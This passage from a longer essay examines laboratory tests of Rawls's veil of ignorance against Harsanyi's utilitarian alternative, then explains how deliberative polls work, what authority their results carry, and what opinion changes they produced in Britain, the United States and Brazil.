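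This reply succeeds against the claim to a strict deduction, but it doesn't show that students fill the gap correctly. Where the description leaves something unspecified, they supply their own attitudes to money and risk, which are as particular to them as Rawls's were to him. The experiments replace one philosopher's intuitions with those of several hundred students, which is better evidence of what people in general would accept but doesn't help establish what the description implies.

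Rawls did make claims about real people in another part of his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the parties' agreement on principles behind the veil from the acceptance of those principles by citizens who live under them. The parties may choose only principles that actual people, given human psychology, could come to support willingly. Rawls claimed that the worst-off would resent a society that sacrificed their prospects to make others richer, but would support one governed by his principles.

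Those are predictions, and evidence about how people feel after years in a low position could count against them, but a veil experiment records only what people choose before they know their position. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon went further and argued that the citizens' point of view is the fundamental one, so Rawls didn't need the original position. If he is right, even a perfect veil experiment would study the wrong agreement.

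### Where the laboratory departs from the original position

Even if Rawls did predict what people would choose behind the veil, an experiment tests that prediction only if the ways it departs from his conditions could not have produced the result. Most groups that did not choose the difference principle chose a floor constraint, so we mainly need to ask whether each departure makes a floor constraint look better than the difference principle.

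The most familiar departure from idealized choice is that the stakes were small. When subjects made individual choices, they received one dollar for every 10,000 dollars of income, so someone in the lowest class might earn little more than a dollar. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to raise the stakes in two ways. They gave some groups distributions with lower floors and higher ceilings. They gave others a 40-dollar credit and had them choose a rule for dividing up deductions from it, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Both changes should have drawn attention to the lowest position, yet only one group in the series chose the difference principle.

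A loss of 40 dollars is still far less serious than a ruined life. When Teng and colleagues had subjects with a low share lose something they needed for later earnings, support for the equal division rose sharply. But a floor set high enough to prevent that loss would have protected those subjects just as well. Higher stakes give people a reason to rule out disaster, and both a floor and the difference principle can do that. Small stakes should therefore make average maximization look more attractive, without much effect on the choice between the other two.

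The fact that subjects know the odds also doesn't favor either prediction much. Besides the danger of an intolerable outcome, Rawls set two conditions for using maximin: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, and cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin secures. Critics of the experiments have focused on the probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Rawls later said that ignorance of the odds plays only a minor role in his argument. It would be rational to protect one's liberties and basic needs even with some idea of the odds.

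Frohlich and Oppenheimer's subjects were also more ignorant than this criticism suggests. When they chose as a group, they knew that a random draw would assign each of them to one of five income classes, but not how many distributions were in the pool or what incomes these contained. In some groups, income depended on a task that the experimenters had not yet revealed. People who don't know how low the lowest income might be have good reason to insist on protection, but again both principles offer it.

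Rawls's parties also guarantee equal basic liberties before they consider incomes, a step the experiments left out. He used maximin mainly to defend those liberties and a social minimum. He argued that someone who would risk their freedom of conscience for a chance of extra benefits does not take their own convictions seriously. But a society can protect liberties and then adopt either the difference principle or a floor, so adding liberties to every option would not obviously favour one over the other. It would mainly change the comparison with unrestricted utilitarianism, which the students saw only as a higher average income but which could sacrifice some people's liberties to benefit others.

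Using income to stand for all primary goods probably made the students more likely to choose a guaranteed minimum. Rawls called self-respect perhaps the most important primary good, and he argued against guaranteeing only a minimum partly because people at the bottom lose self-respect when others advance without regard to them. The students could not choose to protect anyone's self-respect, because only money was at stake, and it's easy to think that people just need a certain amount of money. One student wanted everyone to have the basic things and added, "After that I don't really care," whereas Rawls expected the worst-off to care about what happens above the minimum.

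Knowing who they were may also have inclined the subjects toward a floor. They were university students, and one told the group, "I'm planning to be making a hell of a lot of money." Frohlich and Oppenheimer answer that such expectations were of no use in the laboratory, where a random draw or an unknown task fixed each person's income. They add that if self-knowledge were behind the choices, different kinds of people should have chosen differently. Polish students differed from North American ones in age, economic aspirations and attitudes to risk. Yet under the same conditions, 9 of 12 Polish groups and all 14 North American groups chose a floor, and the difference in their choices was not statistically significant.

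That is some reassurance about national background, but with so few groups, only a large difference would have been detectable. Comparing groups of students also would not reveal a bias that students everywhere share.

Many groups also worried that a high income floor would weaken the incentive to work, and some members argued that people who study and contribute more deserve a higher income. In most of the experiments a random draw set everyone's income, so effort could not change the payoffs. Subjects who argued this way were presumably thinking about the society they lived in. Frohlich and Oppenheimer wanted them to take the question seriously in this way, but Rawls's parties could not use the arguments about desert, because they choose only by their interest in primary goods.

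The worry about incentives also seems to involve misunderstanding the difference principle. One student explained turning against maximizing the lowest income by asking, "why should I work?" But the difference principle allows any inequality that raises the lowest income. If redistribution made people stop working and left the worst-off poorer, the principle would require less redistribution. Subjects had to pass a test on the principles before continuing, but someone can identify the distribution with the highest floor in a table without seeing how incentives would affect the incomes in it. This misunderstanding would lead people to choose a floor over the difference principle.

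Participants in the experiments make no lasting commitment, and this is the feature of the design that most clearly favours the floor principle, which guarantees a minimum and maximizes average utility above it. Rawls's parties bind themselves permanently, and they may not agree to terms they expect to be unable to honour in good faith. He called the burden of keeping such an agreement the "strains of commitment". Under the floor principle, the less advantaged have no assurance of gaining from economic growth and may lose by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a growing labour supply that pushes down the lowest wages while owners and middle-class consumers benefit. Rawls expected the people who lost out to become resentful and withdraw from public life.

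Rawls's main reason for preferring the difference principle to a floor concerns what happens long after the choice. A student who draws the lowest class in an experiment goes home with slightly less money and has no time to become resentful. Frohlich and Oppenheimer did make some groups live with a rule. Subjects corrected spelling mistakes for pay over three rounds, the experimenters taxed and redistributed their earnings, and after each round the subjects reported how satisfied they were. This was a sensible addition, but three rounds of proofreading cannot show how decades of falling behind would affect someone's loyalty.

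Rawls also expected a guaranteed minimum to cause endless disagreement about its level, but each of the groups that set one agreed on a level, after discussions that averaged only about 25 minutes. The levels differed widely between groups. The average floor at the three North American sites was between about 10,300 and 11,300 dollars a year, with standard deviations of 2,600 to 3,900 dollars, while the Polish groups' average was about 19,700. This is some evidence that people with different ideas of a decent minimum can compromise, at least when no one yet knows who will pay for it.

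### Insurance against calamity

Hare explained the appeal of a floor long before the experiments. In a 1973 review of Rawls, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, he objected that Rawls's arguments for maximin are really arguments for insuring against utter calamity. People insure a house against fire because losing it, with no money to buy another, would be a disaster, but they don't arrange the rest of their lives to make the worst outcome as good as possible. In a society rich enough to give even its poorest members a more than acceptable standard of living, someone who reasons this way would accept a small loss to the worst-off in return for a very great gain to others, which maximin forbids.

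Rawls also used the example of insurance, but to answer critics who accused him of making his parties abnormally afraid of risk. He replied that buying insurance doesn't show an abnormal fear of risk, and that even someone who enjoys gambling should refuse to gamble with their liberties and starting position, because a person born into a repressive society may have little chance to take the risks they enjoy. This is a good argument for guaranteeing liberties and a minimum, but it gives no reason to raise the minimum as high as possible, as Rawls came to accept. On this point, the students' choices fit Hare's argument and do not contradict Rawls's considered view.

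In his later introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, quoted in the blog post *Experimental Testing of the Rawlsian Difference Principle* (2014), Rawls still regarded his two principles as the most reasonable form of liberalism but accepted that there were other reasonable forms. One of these replaces the difference principle with the goal of raising general well-being, provided that everyone is assured of "a sufficient level of adequate all-purpose means".

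The post presents this as a concession to Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results, but the quoted passage doesn't mention any experiment, and calling a view reasonable is weaker than saying that people in the original position would choose it. Still, Rawls did think people could reasonably support something close to a floor constraint. A defender of his later position can accept that most groups chose a reasonable principle and still think the arguments for the difference principle are better.

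### Average income and average utility

Harsanyi's simpler complaint is that the experiments did not include his principle among the options. Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked subjects whether to maximize average income, and they described Harsanyi as assuming that people are neutral towards risk. But his theory concerns average utility. The two are equivalent only if an extra thousand dollars is worth as much to a rich household as to a poor one. If it is worth more to the poor household, a distribution with a lower average income can have a higher average utility, and Harsanyi's chooser should prefer that distribution.

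The sample problem that Frohlich and Oppenheimer gave their subjects shows how much this matters. It offered four distributions of yearly household income, in dollars:

| Distribution | Lowest class | Second lowest | Middle | Second highest | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 13,000 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 13,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 | 28,000 |
| 3 | 14,000 | 16,000 | 21,000 | 24,000 | 31,000 |
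| 4 | 15,000 | 16,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 |

At this stage the experimenters withheld the average incomes so that subjects would notice they needed to know how many households were in each class. Suppose the shares, from the highest class to the lowest, are 5%, 10%, 50%, 25% and 10%. Distribution 1 then has the highest average income, at $20,750, while the difference principle selects distribution 4. A floor constraint of $13,000 or $14,000 selects distribution 3, which has the highest average among those that meet it.

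To find out what Harsanyi's chooser would do, we need a measure of how the value of extra income falls as people get richer. Economists often use the function

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $x$ is income and $\gamma$ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When $\gamma = 1$, the logarithm of income takes the function's place. A person with a coefficient of 0 cares only about the average, and higher coefficients mean more caution.

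For each coefficient, the table lists the certain income that the person would value as much as a random place in each distribution. The best option in each row is in bold.

| Coefficient | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **20,750** | 19,150 | 19,850 | 18,050 |
| 1 | **19,720** | 18,890 | 19,470 | 17,960 |
| 2 | 18,630 | 18,610 | **19,100** | 17,860 |
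| 4 | 16,710 | 18,030 | **18,410** | 17,660 |
| 10 | 14,180 | 16,260 | 16,850 | **17,090** |

Distribution 1 is best when the coefficient is below about 1.35, distribution 3 when it is between about 1.35 and about 8, and distribution 4 when it is higher. Distribution 2 is never best.

Someone with a coefficient of 1.35 who was offered an even chance of living on 10,000 or 20,000 dollars a year would accept a certain income of about 13,850 dollars instead. With a coefficient of 8, they would accept about 11,030 dollars, giving up nearly all the possible gain to avoid the bad outcome. Few people are likely to be that cautious. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed class sizes either. With a fifth of households in each class, distribution 3 is best for coefficients between about 0.6 and 6.

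So a moderately cautious follower of Harsanyi would pick the same distribution as someone who wanted a floor of $14,000. Frohlich and Oppenheimer came close to making this point. They cite a 1981 paper by Roger Howe and John Roemer, who modelled the choice behind the veil as a game and showed that the outcome depends on how averse the players are to risk. If the players are moderately risk-averse, the core of the game (the set of outcomes that no coalition of players could improve on for itself) consists of a floor with unconstrained incomes above it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer used this result to predict that their subjects would side with neither philosopher. But if Harsanyi's principle is about utility, it is compatible with moderate risk aversion.

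The choices fit Harsanyi's theory only if subjects imagined living on the incomes in the tables. The calculation treats the figures as yearly incomes, but the subjects were playing for a few dollars. Anyone who judges such a small gamble by its effect on their lifetime wealth should be almost risk-neutral and should have chosen the highest average. The subjects' talk of hunger and shelter suggests that many did imagine living on those incomes.

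The floors that groups chose also complicate the comparison. A typical North American floor of about 11,000 dollars would not have ruled out any distribution in the sample problem, where even distribution 1 gives the lowest class 12,000. Groups with that floor would therefore have chosen the same distribution as people who maximized average income. They still had a reason to demand a floor, because they did not know the distributions in the pool, which might have been much harsher. In one example that subjects saw, maximizing the average left the lowest class with 6,000 dollars.

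A floor constraint also differs from average utility in that it forbids letting the lowest income fall even slightly below the floor, whereas a person maximizing average utility would accept the drop if everyone else gained enough. An experimenter could test which principle groups follow by offering them larger and larger increases in average income in return for small breaches of the floor they had chosen. If groups refused however large the increase, that would count against Harsanyi, whereas choosing a floor from a menu that leaves out average utility does not.

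### When veiled choices bear on justice

Even an experiment without these mismatches would need an argument connecting what people choose to what is just. In *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, Paulo and Pölzler (2020) distinguish two uses of the veil. If Rawls meant it only to illustrate arguments that stand without it, contrary results would show that it misleads, and his argument would lose some of its intuitive appeal. If he meant it to provide a reason for his principles, the results matter more. Paulo and Pölzler don't commit to either reading, but they see good grounds for the second, because a mere illustration could not serve the role Rawls gives the veil in reflective equilibrium.

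On the second reading, if most people behind a veil favour a principle, this is evidence for it. If they don't, the principle loses one source of support but isn't refuted, because there may be other arguments for it. These inferences hold only if the veil is effective, meaning that it makes people more impartial, and robust, meaning that irrelevant details such as the order of the questions don't change the answer.

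Paulo and Pölzler suggest testing whether the veil is effective by comparing people's choices with and without it. If poorer people favour equality and richer people oppose it when there is no veil, an effective veil should weaken that connection between income and choice. Frohlich and Oppenheimer looked for connections between their subjects' backgrounds and their choices, but none of the variants they list removed the veil, so they lack the comparison needed to measure how much impartiality the veil added.

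It is also doubtful that the results are robust, because the order of the tasks mattered so much in Teng and colleagues' experiment. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups agreed with one another across countries and levels of stakes, which is more encouraging, but this shows robustness only to the changes those experiments tested.

Some philosophers would dismiss all such evidence because the subjects had no training in ethics. Paulo and Pölzler reply that the order and wording of questions also influence professional philosophers, and that researchers can exclude people who fail comprehension tests and can run the same experiments on philosophers. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help with the misunderstanding about incentives, which a basic comprehension test might well miss.

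Data from veil experiments bear more directly on arguments that need only a thin veil. Paulo and Pölzler give an example from medical ethics, where Peter Singer and his colleagues defended quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long and how well a patient can expect to live. Singer and his colleagues argued that if two self-interested people both needed life-saving treatment, and knew both patients' conditions but not which patient they were, they would give the treatment to the one with more to gain. An experimenter can reproduce nearly all of these conditions. For the same reason, Harsanyi's thin veil is easier to reproduce than Rawls's thick one, provided the experimenter can also measure utility.

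The experiments count against a widespread reading of Rawls, on which anyone who doesn't know their own position will see that it is prudent to make the worst position as good as possible. About 400 people considered that option, most after a discussion with others who would share the result, and almost all of their groups preferred something else. A defender of the difference principle has to argue from reciprocity, self-respect and long-term stability instead, as Rawls came to do. Because the experiments left those considerations out, they are better evidence that people want a guaranteed minimum than that people would refuse to do more for the worst-off.

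## How a deliberative poll works and what it claims to measure

Veil experiments withhold information from their subjects, while deliberative polling began with James Fishkin's concern that voters know too little. Voters have little incentive to study the issues, a problem known as rational ignorance. Fishkin first proposed a deliberative poll in an August 1988 *Atlantic Monthly* article, according to *Deliberative Polling®* (2009), an entry in Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation methods.

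This makes ordinary polls hard to interpret, because people often answer questions they have barely thought about. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "nonattitudes" in 1964. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) suggest that "minimal attitudes" may more often be the accurate term.

George Gallup, the pioneer of scientific polling, thought that newspapers and radio would in effect gather the whole country into one town meeting, and that his polls would record the informed opinion that came out of it. Fishkin (2000), in *Virtual Democratic Possibilities*, answers that the room was so big that no one was paying much attention. He concludes that democratic institutions usually face a choice between "debilitated but actual" opinion, which people hold but formed with little information or thought, and "deliberative but counterfactual" opinion,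 which they would hold under better conditions but few actually do.

Fishkin finds the same choice in the arguments over the American Constitution. James Madison wanted a small body of representatives to refine the public's views through debate, while the Anti-Federalists wanted an assembly that mirrored the people as they were. A deliberative poll tries to do both by choosing citizens at random and giving them time to debate.

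### The weekend step by step

Interviewers first survey a random sample on the policy questions, then invite the respondents to the event. They call each number several times so that the sample isn't limited to the people who are easiest to reach. They may also ask for the person in the household with the next birthday, because women answer household phones more often. According to Participedia, an event usually has 130 to 450 participants, and organizers typically pay them $75 to $200 a day, which makes it easier for poorer people to attend.

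Participants receive a briefing document with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue typically checks it for balance and accuracy. The proposals are already prominent in debate among political elites, so the document restricts the options much as Frohlich and Oppenheimer's list of principles did. It will probably leave out an idea that no politician takes seriously, even if many participants might have liked it.

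At the event, which usually lasts a weekend, organizers assign people at random to small groups. Trained moderators keep the discussion civil, encourage quiet members, restrain talkative ones and make sure every major argument in the briefing comes up. They don't tell anyone how to reason, and participants may argue from self-interest or tell personal stories. Each group also drafts questions for a panel of policymakers and experts with opposing views. The questions concern the costs and consequences of policies, on which the panellists will probably disagree. At the end, everyone answers the original survey questions again on a confidential form.

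The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people spent two days discussing crime and questioning representatives of the three main British parties. In *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab counts more than 150 polls since then, in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

Organizers check whether the participants differ from people who answered the first survey but stayed home. Many polls also survey a control group, a separate random sample that does not deliberate. If news events are changing people's minds, the control group's answers should change too.

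The experiment begins before the weekend, because people who expect to take part in a televised event start reading and talking about the issues. Fishkin and Luskin consider this period less than ideal, since people mostly consult sources and friends they already agree with. In a deliberative poll held before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro, organizers also surveyed participants when they arrived. By then, supporters of the euro had learned more of the facts that favoured it, and opponents more of the facts against it. During the weekend, each side learned more of the facts it had avoided.

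### Why nobody has to agree

Unlike Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups, groups in a deliberative poll decide only which questions to put to the panel, and they often pick a question because they disagree about the answer. The poll's result is a set of percentages, so a 55 to 45 split is as much a result as complete agreement.

This design is mainly meant to avoid pressure to conform. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion pushes groups further in the direction they already lean, and experiments with mock juries seem to support him. *Fishkin and Luskin respond to Lupia part 2*, a reply to a critic, argues that juries are less diverse than deliberative poll groups, hear less balanced arguments and have to reach a decision, by consensus if possible. A participant in a deliberative poll can disagree with the whole group on the final questionnaire without anyone in the room knowing.

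Unanimity also makes more sense behind a veil than in a deliberative poll. Rawls's parties can all agree because they don't know of any interests that would divide them. A steelworker and a car buyer who have heard every argument about a tariff may still disagree, because the tariff helps one and costs the other money. If a poll's organizers required them to agree, the result would partly measure who was better at bargaining. But when Frohlich and Oppenheimer's subjects did agree on a principle, everyone in the group had accepted it, whereas a majority in a deliberative poll leaves a minority who heard the same arguments and still reject its view.

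### A conditional claim

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab says the changes in opinion represent "the conclusions the public would reach" if people had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged. This hypothetical claim does not predict how people will vote or imply that the conclusions are correct.

In their reply to Lupia, Fishkin and Luskin make a more modest claim. They say they should claim only that this kind of deliberation has effects of the sort they describe and is "relevant for what we might hope for" in a public that learned, thought and talked more. A poll's result can be relevant in this sense and still differ from what such a public would conclude.

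Fishkin and Luskin are more ambitious when they compare their method with thought experiments like Rawls's. Like Frohlich and Oppenheimer, they object to the controversial assumptions a philosopher must make to work out what people would choose in an imaginary situation. Fishkin had argued in 1992 that even trivial changes in the description of the situation can lead to dramatically different principles. He and Luskin propose to describe the situation only thinly and let real participants fill in the rest. Their experiments take place "in the actual world of politics and policy", without a veil of ignorance.

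This removes some of the arbitrariness, because participants bring their own values and interests instead of having a theorist invent them. The organizers still decide what counts as balanced, whom to put on the panel and how long people talk. Fishkin and Luskin list as open questions how much the moderators, the briefing materials and the mix of people in each group affect the results. If a different but equally defensible briefing would reverse a result, the arbitrariness has only moved from the description of the choosers to the design of the event. The advisory board gives some protection, since people on opposite sides can object to a slanted document.

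Anyone who uses the second survey's results to justify a policy has to infer that the sample represents the public, that its final answers are considered opinions, and that considered opinions have some authority.

### From the sample to the public

Random selection gives everyone an equal chance of being invited, but people can decline. Fishkin and Luskin report that participants are generally slightly older, slightly better educated and slightly more interested in the topic than those who stay at home.

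Chance also matters. If 300 people take part and half of them favour a proposal, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{300}} \approx 0.057,$$

or about 6 percentage points. This formula assumes that each person answers independently, but members of the same small group have heard the same remarks. The standard correction multiplies the margin by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between the answers of its members. With groups of 15 and a correlation of 0.05, the margin rises to about 7.4 points, which is still narrow enough to be useful.

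A bigger difficulty is that participants no longer resemble the public once they have deliberated. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Poll Aims to Create an 'Authentic Public Voice'* raised this worry before the first American poll. Norman Bradburn of the National Opinion Research Center agreed that participants "will have done something that we think most people haven't done". The organizers want that difference. They need to infer that other people would have responded similarly to the same weekend, and random selection gives them good grounds for that inference.

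A deliberative poll gives weaker grounds for saying what would happen if the whole country deliberated at once, because parties and broadcasters would presumably behave differently if the electorate were informed. In *Deliberation Day*, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman claim only to make "cautious generalizations" from deliberative polls to the rest of the population.

### From the second survey to considered opinion

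Fishkin and Luskin define deliberation as weighing competing considerations through discussion that meets five conditions:

- Participants support their arguments with reasonably accurate facts.
- Arguments meet counterarguments.
- People are willing to talk and to listen civilly.
- They judge arguments on their merits and not by who makes them.
- Every point of view with significant support in the population gets attention.

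The conditions cover only procedure, so someone who listens politely to both sides and then reasons badly has still met them. Organizers can check whether a briefing is accurate, but they can't easily tell whether a participant accepted an argument on its merits or because they liked the person making it. A control group helps to show that the event changed people's opinions, but it doesn't show that better reflection caused the change. Critics have suggested other causes, such as being watched.

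Fishkin and Luskin also write that participants who change their views realize that their initial positions "were not where they really wanted to be", which is more than two surveys can show. A participant who drops a pension plan after learning what it costs may be like Yudkowsky's Fred, who asked for the wrong box only because he was mistaken about where the diamond was. But a participant who comes to care more about other people's pensions has changed what they want, and the surveys can't show whether the new wish is more truly theirs.

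### From considered opinion to authority

Even if a poll accurately shows what an informed public would want, a government needs a reason to act on it. In *When the People Speak* (2009), Fishkin compared the public to a patient. We think patients should know what they are agreeing to when they consent to a medical procedure, and he thought similar considerations apply to the consent of "we the people". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the medical doctrine replaced trust in doctors' decisions with an ethos that sought to put patients in charge of their own care.

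Patients, however, consent for themselves, whereas members of a public disagree with one another. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (2011) points out that saying "the people" chose a policy obscures the fact that some of them chose a competing one. It adds that voters very rarely get to choose a single policy directly. Participants in a deliberative poll can be asked about each policy separately, but majority support for a policy still doesn't mean that the minority consented to it.

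People outside the sample haven't consented to anything either, so their situation is more like that of an unconscious patient. Doctors treating such a patient try to do what the patient would have chosen. If they are sure that a Jehovah's Witness would have refused a blood transfusion, they should not give one, even if it would serve the patient's interests best. In *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, the philosopher Arnon Keren argues that governments have no similar duty to follow the public's hypothetical informed choice.

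One of his reasons is that respecting the Witness's values sacrifices only the Witness's own interests. If a government follows a hypothetical majority when another policy would be better, it sacrifices some people's interests to other people's values.

His other reason is that a majority's opinions may be inconsistent even when each person's are consistent. Suppose a poll asks three people about a power station:

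| Person | Demand for electricity will exceed supply | If it will, we should build the station | We should build the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but only A accepts both, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If a government follows the vote on the station, it will go against what those two majority opinions together imply. So it cannot assume that the majority's informed choice expresses the majority's values the way a patient's choice expresses the patient's values.

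Ordinary elections have both problems too, but Keren thinks they have a source of authority that hypothetical votes lack. He extends Dworkin's objection to Rawls from hypothetical agreements to hypothetical votes. If communities have a right to govern themselves, it covers the decisions they actually make. Some benefits of democracy, such as its effect on citizens' characters, also require people to take part.

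Keren further argues that we infer a patient's hypothetical choice from values we know the patient holds, while a poll only shows what people say after an experiment. This argument is less convincing, since participants' final answers still express the values they brought with them if only new facts changed their minds. The argument is stronger where discussion changes the values themselves.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such groups the power to decide. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, grants that a deliberative poll plausibly shows what an informed public would think. But she argues that if a government should follow the poll because its participants deliberate well, experts might do better. If it should follow the poll because participants resemble the wider public, they also share the public's disagreements. Lafont (2020), in *Against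 Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, argues that when a sample is divided, citizens outside it have no more reason to think the majority shares their values than to think the minority does, so accepting its decision would be "blind deference".

Lafont overstates this. If 65% of a random sample supports a policy after deliberating, a citizen who has no idea what they would have concluded has roughly a 65% chance of agreeing with the majority. But people usually know something about their own values, and a pacifist has little reason to expect to agree with the majority in a poll on defence. Organizers could help by publishing participants' final opinions, grouped by the opinions they started with. Even if a citizen would probably have agreed with a decision, that doesn't give anyone the right to impose it.

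Fishkin and Luskin claim only that a deliberative poll, like Rawls's original position, has "some recommending force" for policymakers and, at least conditionally, for the public. People should judge policies on their merits, but they already take cues from ordinary polls, and a deliberative poll gives them better cues. Keren notes that Fishkin often doesn't take a position on the results' significance, and that some of his writing suggests they have real authority.

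Most of the objections are much weaker if the result is only advice, because advising people doesn't require their consent. Keren suggests that such advice could help explain why the public disagrees with scientists, since it is often unclear whether the cause is ignorance or a difference of interests. Participants in a deliberative poll share the public's interests but have more of the scientists' knowledge. If they come to agree with the scientists, ignorance probably explains much of the disagreement. If they still side with the public, the scientists should look for another explanation.

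Lafont accepts deliberative polls as a source of information and arguments, but she warns against voters simply copying the result. If enough of them did, a proposal with 65% support might win 80% of the vote in a referendum and look far more popular than it was.

Organizations have sometimes adopted the advice as their decision. In 2006 the Greek party PASOK asked 153 residents of Marousi to deliberate about six possible candidates for mayor. According to Participedia, their final survey was officially advisory, but the party adopted its result. A party can choose its candidates however it likes, but a government that bound a whole country in this way would need to justify the decision to the people who did not take part, and showing that they would probably have agreed is not enough.

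## What deliberation changes in people's opinions

Measuring the effects of a deliberative poll requires knowing what participants learned, how far their average opinion moved (the net change), and how many individuals changed their opinions in either direction (the gross change). All three are needed because participants can learn a great deal without changing their minds, and the average can stay the same even when half of them change their answers. Deliberation can also change the structure of opinion, by leading people who still disagree to place the options along the same line.

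### Crime in Britain, 1994

*Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) analysed the first deliberative poll in unusual detail, although the poll had no control group. Interviewers questioned 869 people drawn at random from the electoral registers, and 301 of them came to Manchester to deliberate. These participants differed significantly from the other interviewees on only 14 of 102 questions. But they started out better informed, and on five of the eight factual questions they were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer.

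Participants learned a lot about prisons over the weekend. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%, and the share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. General political knowledge, such as the number of members of parliament, did not improve. The test had only eight true-or-false questions, and the two facts that participants learned best are both useful to someone arguing against prison, so the test can't show whether they learned as much that would help the other side.

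The questionnaire also had 49 questions about policy and three about debatable factual claims, such as whether prison hardens criminals. The average answer changed significantly on 35 of these 52 questions. The table gives six of the policy questions, with answers on a scale from 1 (most opposed) to 5 (most in favour).

| Proposal | Average before | Average after | Gave a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
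| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 65% |
| Stiffer sentences generally | 4.18 | 3.79 | 53% |
| Right to silence under police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 | 60% |
| Police on duty carry guns | 2.67 | 2.36 | 51% |
| Death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 | 42% |
| End the presumption of innocence | 2.66 | 2.64 | 55% |

Luskin and colleagues argue that a shift of a full point would be close to unattainable, because many people start in the middle of the scale and others already hold the view they would hold with more information. A half-point shift may therefore be more substantial than it looks. The same kind of change looks larger in percentages. According to The Independent's *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions*, the share who thought prison an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%.

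Over the weekend, the participants mainly lost confidence in prison for people who weren't dangerous and gained respect for the rights of suspects. They still leaned clearly towards stiffer sentences, and they supported the death penalty and tougher prison life as much as before.

Over the weekend, 42% of participants changed their answer about the death penalty and 55% changed their answer about the presumption of innocence. On the presumption of innocence, 18% of participants switched sides. These changes cancelled out, so the averages showed no effect on either question.

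Some of this movement would have happened without deliberation. Converse compared people's answers to the same question two years apart and found that many people seemed to be answering at random. In Manchester, nobody asked a group that stayed home the same questions twice, so we can't tell how many participants reconsidered and how many had never had a settled answer. Random answers mostly cancel out in an average, so the net changes are better evidence than individual changes that the weekend had an effect.

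### Republicans and Democrats in Dallas

America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and all but three completed the event. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times, which makes the results much easier to interpret. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report them in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

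Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 of these as extremely polarized. For a proposal to qualify, at least 15% of each party had to start at opposite ends of the scale, and most of the party members who took a position had to be on the same side as their party's extreme. These are the average ratings for seven of the 26, before and after the weekend:

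| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
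| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 → 7.94 | 3.50 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Republicans changed most on immigration. The share who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying for legal status fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats changed most on expensive new programmes. Their support for the newborn bond fell from 62% to 21% after they raised worries about the national debt.

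When the parties moved closer, they sometimes did so by shifting in the same direction. Both came to like the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, more. Support for the $15 minimum wage fell in both parties, and the gap narrowed because support fell further among Democrats, most of whom still favoured the increase. The gap on the Green New Deal grew slightly.

The control group's answers hardly changed, so neither the news that month nor answering the questions twice can explain these shifts. By Fishkin and colleagues' count, the parties drew significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals, compared with the control group. That count includes the trade agreement, which both parties ended up favouring although the gap between them did not shrink significantly.

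People who had started at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26 extremely polarized proposals. They could only move inwards, so chance alone would have produced some of this movement, but it was also significant when compared with the control group's. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not been extremely polarized.

Participants also rated their feelings towards each party on a "thermometer", which usually runs from 0 to 100. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings stayed at about 20. These are large changes for a single weekend, though the final ratings were still unfavorable.

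### Civil servants' pay and the Roma

Most of the detailed evidence comes from rich countries. In June 2009, however, 226 people in Porto Alegre, Brazil, spent two days discussing the careers of civil servants in their state. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab lists what they thought should determine pay rises:

| Basis for a pay rise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 81% | 61% |
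| Evaluation by co-workers | 72% | 52% |
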